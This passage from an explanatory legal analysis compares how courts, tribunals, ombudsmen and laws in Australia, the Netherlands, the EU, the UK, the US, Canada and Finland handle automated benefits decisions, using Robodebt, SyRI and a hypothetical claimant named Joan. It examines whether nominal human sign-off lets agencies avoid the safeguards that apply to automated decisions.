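Mr Pintarich owed the Australian tax office a large sum. An official entered some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter saying that the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid it, but the office later said that it had sent the letter by mistake and that he still owed interest. The Full Federal Court agreed by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion by thinking about the matter, as well as some outward sign of that conclusion. The letter looked like an outward sign, but no official had considered whether to waive the interest.

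Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to automation, and that people should be able to rely on a letter like this from an agency.

The ruling creates two risks. An agency may be able to disown a favourable automated letter after the recipient has acted on it, and a tribunal that can review only "decisions" may be unable to review an unfavourable one. Australian benefits law largely avoids the second risk by treating a computer's decision as an official's. But Robodebt's first letters only asked people to explain a discrepancy, so the pressure on them began before they had a debt decision to challenge. Legislation could remove both risks by providing that whatever an agency sends out as its decision counts as one, whether or not a person considered it.

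### Remedies that reach the system

The Royal Commission called Robodebt a systemic failure on which "individual recourse to review could make no impression". Other forms of recourse can address the rule or the system itself, but their powers vary widely.

| Route | What it can order | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tribunal | A new decision for the person who appealed | The agency may ignore the reasoning in other cases |
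| Court case by one person | A declaration that the agency's method is unlawful | The agency can try to end the case by giving in |
| Class action | Compensation for a group, often through a settlement | It is slow, and some people may have to register |
| Challenge by an association | In some countries, a ruling that the law behind a system is not binding | It may bring individuals no money |
| Ombudsman | Usually nothing, but can demand documents and recommend changes | The agency can refuse |
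| Public auditor | Usually nothing, but can test a system and publish the results | The agency can refuse |

Tribunals are the easiest place to start because they already hear the cases. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia's new tribunal publish first-stage benefit rulings that involve significant points of law, and that departments alert senior staff to them. If the March 2017 ruling had been published, lawyers could have cited it in the many cases that followed, but publication would not have forced the department to stop.

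An agency that loses on a point of law at a tribunal could be required, within, say, 60 days, either to appeal to a court or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. Human Services could then not have accepted a loss on averaging in one case and continued the practice in others. Such a requirement would be safer than making every tribunal ruling binding on the agency in similar cases, because tribunal members make mistakes too. Some members accepted averaging, and if one of them had made the first ruling on it, a binding rule could have made things worse.

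Courts could also be more willing to rule on a general practice after an agency has withdrawn its claim against one person. Associations have an advantage here, because an agency can't end their case by cancelling one person's debt.

The best example is SyRI, a Dutch system that combined records from different public bodies, including tax and benefit data, to flag people who might be committing fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation challenged the law behind it. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law violated the right to private life because the system was not transparent enough to check properly. The court ruled that the law had no binding effect, and the government didn't appeal. The groups did not need to find anyone SyRI had wrongly flagged, which would have been difficult because people didn't necessarily know they had been flagged.

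The SyRI judgment stopped the system but didn't compensate its victims. The court couldn't assess how accurate the model was because the government had kept it secret. Parliament can also legislate again, and in 2024 it approved a law on data sharing that critics have nicknamed "Super SyRI".

Ombudsmen and auditors don't need a claimant, and they can investigate before many people have been harmed. But they depend on agencies to tell them the truth and to act on what they find. The Royal Commission recommended that agency heads have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission considers that the Royal Commission's recommendations on this have since been implemented. The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated decisions. An auditor that could recalculate a hundred randomly chosen cases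 by hand would have found Robodebt's error in a week or so.

Even so, all the court routes in the table depend on finding something unlawful. Carney doubts that the old safeguards would have ended a scheme identical to Robodebt but lawful, or one that used a sophisticated learned model, without a change of government. He thinks Australia's reforms since Robodebt have given individuals adequate ways to correct their own cases but have done too little about harm to whole groups, and that a new scheme's workings could still remain secret.

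His example is realistic. The Department of Social Services had advised that averaging would need a new law, and parliament could have passed one in 2015. The warehouse worker's A$2,275 debt would then have been lawful, and neither Amato's lawsuit nor the class action would have had the same grounds. An auditor could still have shown that the sums didn't match what people earned, but only parliament could have changed the rule.

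## What current laws demand of agencies and give to individuals

A law can require an agency to tell Joan that software helped to refuse her claim, yet give her no remedy if the agency fails to do so. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) calls such a requirement an agency duty. Her caseworker's superiors can enforce it through the agency's chain of command, but Joan can't. An affected-person right is one she can invoke herself, for example by going to court.

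Some laws give individuals rights that only the government can enforce. Colorado's new AI law, which takes effect in January 2027, entitles consumers to notice, correction and human review, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

Agency duties can still do a lot of good, because an agency that obeys one will inform every claimant, including the many who would never complain. But these duties do much less when an agency's leaders would rather not know about a problem, as with Robodebt.

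### Duties before rights in North Carolina

Gaikwad and colleagues used this distinction to study how North Carolina governs AI in its own agencies. They interviewed nine members of the council that advises the state on AI, five before it published a plan in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also analysed 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina. They used language models to draft classifications of the passages, and people checked the results.

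By September 2026, the state's agencies had to keep inventories of their AI systems, monitor them and document that they followed the rules. Gaikwad and colleagues found nothing in force that gave a person an AI-specific right to challenge a decision or have it corrected. A state policy from August 2025 tells agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it disclaims any enforceable right.

The July plan also recommends a channel for public feedback by December 2026, disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions by March 2027, and staff in each Cabinet agency to take up concerns by December 2027. It commits the state to having a person make the final decision on benefits, though this gives claimants no new way to complain. All of this is advisory, and one council member contrasted the "recommendations" in the strategic roadmap with the "mandates" in the budget.

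Inventories came before remedies for individuals because a governor can order agencies to list their systems, but only the legislature can create a right to sue. An existing office can also keep an inventory, whereas a complaints process needs new staff and legal powers.

People who are refused public assistance in North Carolina can still appeal to a county hearing, then a state hearing and then a court. That may be all Joan needs for a mistake like the laundry wages. An appeal would help her less with a fraud score, because she has little reason to question a score she has never heard of.

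Gaikwad and colleagues warn of "legitimacy before protection", in which inventories and published plans reassure people before they can challenge anything. They haven't shown that this is happening. They suggest checking, for example, whether the new feedback channel names an office that receives complaints and has the power to act on them. Their evidence is also narrow, since they used only one report for each of the other 18 states and interviewed no residents.

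Readers can ask the same questions of any law. Must the agency tell the person that it uses AI? Who oversees the system, and can they change the result? Who reviews a disputed decision? Can the person enforce any of these requirements, and from what date?

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI, including AI that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits.

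Article 14 of the Act requires developers to build such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency whose caseworker could only send Joan's refusal back into the queue would struggle to show that it had complied.

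These articles leave a difficulty similar to the one facing the Australian aged-care assessors. If the law on a benefit allows only one result, an override button doesn't make a different result lawful. Article 14 requires the abilities it lists only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", so an agency could argue that no override is appropriate for such a benefit.

Article 26 also requires agencies to tell people when high-risk AI makes or helps make decisions about them. Joan would be entitled to this notice even if her caseworker signed the refusal. Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before it first uses a system. It must describe who might be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify a regulator of the results but doesn't need the regulator's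 approval. Article 27 is close to the first stage of Green's proposal but doesn't include the second.

These are all duties on developers and agencies, whereas Article 86 gives a right to the affected person. If an agency uses the output of high-risk AI to make a decision that significantly affects Joan, and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can require the agency to explain the part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. She can also complain to a regulator under Article 85, but neither article entitles her to a new decision.

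Most of these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed Articles 14, 26 and 27 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for benefits and similar uses, because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. For systems already in use by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless a system's design changes significantly. An agency that started using a benefits model on 1 November 2027 could run it for two years and nine months before these duties applied.

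The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear. The postponement covers only part of the Act's third chapter, and the right is in Article 86, in the ninth chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk AI, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part, so an agency could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. The exemption for existing systems could delay the right further, because it applies to the whole regulation and not just the postponed part.

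The Act leaves a bigger gap for people like Joan because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, although more elaborate expert systems can count as AI. The Act probably covers her fraud score but not her refusal, which follows from a fixed income limit. It probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's division by 26 either.

### Two credit checks and the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and makes no distinction between a machine-learning model and a hand-written rule. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

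The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. Under the first two, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Public agencies mostly rely on the third. The authorising law must include "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 doesn't list them, so Joan's protection would depend largely on the law her own parliament had written.

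People can enforce any rights they have under the GDPR by complaining to a data protection authority, going to court and claiming compensation. Agencies must also tell people when they make solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, both about private credit checks, have strengthened Article 22. In the first, a bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA answered only in general terms and said the bank made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

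The Court worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant might get no explanation of the score, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one and the bank couldn't. The same could happen between public bodies. Suppose the tax office scored claimants and Joan's agency refused nearly everyone with a low score. Under the Court's ruling, Joan could argue that the tax office's score was itself a decision.

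In the other case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an operator refused a customer a mobile phone contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It might be enough to explain how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the one that would have pointed Joan to the laundry when she was refused her hardship loan. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough, because hardly anyone could follow it.

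The Court also ruled that a company claiming part of its method as a trade secret must show that part to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU, and replaced it on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules don't apply to earlier decisions.

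Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which inserted the new Articles 22A to 22D, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When such a decision significantly affects someone, Article 22C requires safeguards that:

- give the person information about the decision
- let her make representations about it
- let her obtain human intervention
- let her contest it.

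Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A disability benefits agency can fully automate such a decision only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either required or authorised by law or necessary for a contract. Joan's claim depends on her income, so this rule wouldn't protect her.

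The Article 22C safeguards are rights of a kind, because Joan can complain to the data protection regulator or sue, and a breach can bring the higher level of fine. An agency must let her obtain human intervention, but the article doesn't specify that the human reviewer can replace the decision. The reviewer might open her file, see the same laundry wages and confirm the refusal. Joan has stronger protection in the ordinary benefits appeal. In Britain, that appeal ends at an independent tribunal and is available whether a person or a computer made the decision.

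The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It only requires people applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was produced by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. Ministers can make regulations, which Parliament must approve, declaring that particular kinds of involvement do or don't count as meaningful. They could rule out a four-minute check on a locked screen, or declare that any official's approval is enough.

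The same Act sets a much looser test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if no human had an "opportunity" to "accept, reject or influence" them. Joan's caseworker formally has that opportunity each time he clicks on a proposal. Parliament chose different words for everyone else, so a lawyer could argue that other agencies need more than an opportunity. The regulator began consulting on new guidance on 31 March 2026, and examples from benefits work would help agencies more than another general definition.

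### Two White House memos

American federal agencies follow instructions on AI from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety. In April 2025, under a new president, OMB replaced it with a memo about high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects.

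The 2025 memo kept much of the 2024 memo. Besides testing and impact assessments, agencies must still monitor each system, train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. The 2025 memo also requires an official to sign a statement accepting the risk. People affected must still have access to human review and a chance to appeal, though only "when appropriate".

The 2025 memo dropped three protections. Agencies no longer have to notify a person when AI leads to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits. They also no longer have to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human, which the earlier memo required where practicable, except in fraud detection. The 2025 memo also removed the separate duty to compare results between demographic groups and reduce disparities, although impact assessments must still cover civil rights.

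Losing the notice also weakens the appeal that remains, because a person can hardly ask for a human to check what the AI did if she doesn't know an AI was used.

Agencies responded to the April 2026 deadline in very different ways. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance entries for 90 high-impact systems. The department moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them, which exempted them. The State Department's list had no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact systems.

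The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot. That is easy to defend if staff use them as general office assistants, because a tool that edits emails is not the principal basis for a decision or action. Other agencies' choices deserve more suspicion. The health department put four systems under the stricter rules in 2024, but FedScoop found none of them on the department's later list of high-impact uses. The Department of Homeland Security switched on a high-impact system on 11 June and marked the appeal process as not applicable, although an expert told FedScoop that the system could lead to someone being detained or prevented from travelling. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that the department failed to meet even the current minimal standards of transparency.

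Human oversight also needs staff. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

Neither memo lets an affected person sue an agency for ignoring it. She has to rely on the constitutional right to due process and whatever appeals the law on her benefit provides. Both memos also exclude systems that only follow rules written by people, and neither binds the states. They would not have covered MiDAS, a state system that only followed such rules.

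### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound most federal departments since April 2020. Like the American memos, it is an internal government instruction, but unlike them it covers both hand-written rules and learned models, and any system that assists or replaces an official's judgment.

Before using a system, a department answers a long questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected. The answers determine an impact level from I to IV, and the department must publish the results. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse, people must step in at specified points and a person must make the final decision.

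Before a decision, departments must tell people in plain language that a system will make all or part of it, unless the system is level I. Afterwards, they must explain how and why they reached the decision and tell the person about any way to challenge it. The directive doesn't create a new appeal, so someone who has no existing way to challenge the decision gets only the explanation.

Joan would learn more under this directive than under any of the American rules. But the department scores its own questionnaire, and a low score means less work for it. A person can't sue just because a department broke the directive, though she can ask a court to review the decision. Gaikwad and colleagues point out that the government can amend the directive without parliament. A proposed AI statute, which would mainly have regulated companies, lapsed in January 2025.

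### Finland's limits on what a computer may decide

Finland took a different approach in amendments to its administrative law that came into force in May 2023. The Finnish constitution makes officials personally answerable for the lawfulness of their actions, and parliament's constitutional committee had objected that nobody could tell which official answered for a decision made by a computer. The amendments therefore limit what computers may decide and require agencies to decide in advance who is responsible.

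An agency may let a computer decide a case only if no part of it calls for individual judgment, or if an official has already judged the parts that do. The computer must follow rules that people drew up beforehand from the law, which excludes decisions by machine-learning models. The agency must also test the process, monitor its quality and formally decide to put it into use. It must document the rules and who is responsible for them, which leaves a record of who approved the rules if they turn out to be wrong.

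The agency must state in the decision that a computer made it and where the person can find out more. Unless the agency gave her what she asked for, she must also be able to demand a correction free of charge, and a human must handle that demand.

This fits Joan's housing benefit claim well. Applying a fixed income limit requires no individual judgment, so a Finnish agency could automate her refusal. But she would know the decision was automated and could take her payslip to an official. Supporters of more automation say they want something close to this.

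The weak point is that the agency itself assesses which cases need no judgment. Somebody could easily put Joan's claim in that group without considering whether tax records go out of date. Finland's 2023 rules also cover only decisions that a computer makes. A learned model can still score claims and recommend outcomes, and the rules don't cover the decision if an official signs it.

### The laws compared

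| Law | Must the agency tell the person? | Who oversees, and can they change the result? | Who reviews? | Can the person enforce it? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if high-risk AI makes or assists the decision | Trained staff with authority, using a system that allows overrides | No new review | She can demand an explanation and complain to a regulator | December 2027, or August 2030 for many existing public systems; unclear for explanations |
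| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if solely automated | No routine overseer required | A person, or as national law provides | Yes | May 2018 |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Yes, if no meaningful human involvement | No routine overseer required | A person, whose powers are not specified | Yes | February 2026 |
| US memo of 2025 | No | Trained staff, whose powers are not specified | A person, "when appropriate" | No | April 2026 |
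| Canada's directive | Yes, above the lowest impact level | A person decides at the two highest levels | Existing appeal bodies | Not directly | April 2020 |
| Finland's 2023 law | Yes, if a computer decides | Named officials answer for the process, not for checking each case | A person, free of charge | Yes | May 2023 |

The GDPR, the British articles and the Finnish law give people the strongest rights, but only when a machine decides alone. The AI Act, the American memo and the Canadian directive also cover machines that assist officials, but they give people much weaker rights. Because a system proposed Joan's refusal and a caseworker signed it, the stronger rights tend not to apply, which leaves her with only the weaker ones.

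### When a signature takes a case outside the law

Suppose Joan's agency issues her refusal at midnight without human involvement. Under the British articles, it must tell her about the automated decision, hear her representations, let her reach a human and let her contest the result. If her caseworker instead clicks "accept" the next morning and the agency treats this as a human decision, those safeguards no longer apply, even though the laundry wages are still in the file and Joan still can't pay her rent.

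An agency can therefore escape a law that covers only "solely" automated decisions by adding a person, however little that person does. Twenty of the 41 policies that Green collected cover only such decisions. The cheapest option for the agency is a caseworker without the time or power to change results, who also provides the least useful oversight.

Regulators have tried to prevent this. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The person must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and consider all the relevant data. Joan's caseworker fails that test, since a rejected proposal comes back unchanged. The SCHUFA ruling also helps, because the court considered how heavily the final decision-maker relies on the score.

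It is still difficult to prove that an official's involvement was only a formality. The rate at which officials agree with the system can be misleading. If a system gets 500 of 10,000 claims wrong, perfect reviewers would change those 500 results and accept the other 95%. Reviewers who fixed 200 errors but made 285 new ones would also accept about 95%. An agreement rate near 100% is a bad sign unless the system is almost perfect, but a lower rate proves little. A better test would be to plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them.

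Joan's more immediate problem is that the agency classifies its own decisions. If it considers her caseworker's involvement meaningful, it won't send her the notice required for automated decisions. She then sees a letter with an official's name on it and has no reason to suspect that he spent four minutes on her case. To dispute the classification, she would have to find out about the time limit and the locked income field from the agency.

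Courts might not examine how software shaped a decision that an official signed, either. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant for a Canadian work permit objected to the immigration department's use of software called Chinook. The Federal Court accepted that software had assembled material for the decision, but held that a visa officer had made it, and then considered only whether the decision was reasonable. That approach is sensible if the reasons can stand on their own, but offers little protection if the software determined what the officer saw. In Britain, Joan's lawyer could also argue that the agency breached its *Tameside* duty by not inquiring properly into the system.

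Wider wording still leaves some uses of AI outside the rules. The American memo can apply whether or not a human oversees the decision, so a human signature alone doesn't exempt a system. But agencies can argue that the output was not "a principal basis" for the decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Yet the budget office lists pre-employment screening among the uses it presumes to be high-impact, so the outcome depends on whether a hiring manager relies on the AI or merely consults it. Joan's agency could likewise say that her caseworker merely consulted the AI.

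Lawmakers could instead give people the same basic rights whether a person or an AI decides. Every refusal would list the facts behind it and name someone with the power to correct them, and Joan wouldn't have to prove anything about her caseworker. Because these rights would come with the refusal and not with the use of AI, agencies wouldn't need to send notices about every spelling checker. Extra duties, such as testing a model for bias, could still depend on how much influence the model has, with levels like Canada's.

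If a law does distinguish between human and automated decisions, it should make the agency prove which kind a decision is. Joan's refusal would count as automated unless the agency could show, by planting errors or running a similar test, that its caseworkers notice wrong results and can change them.
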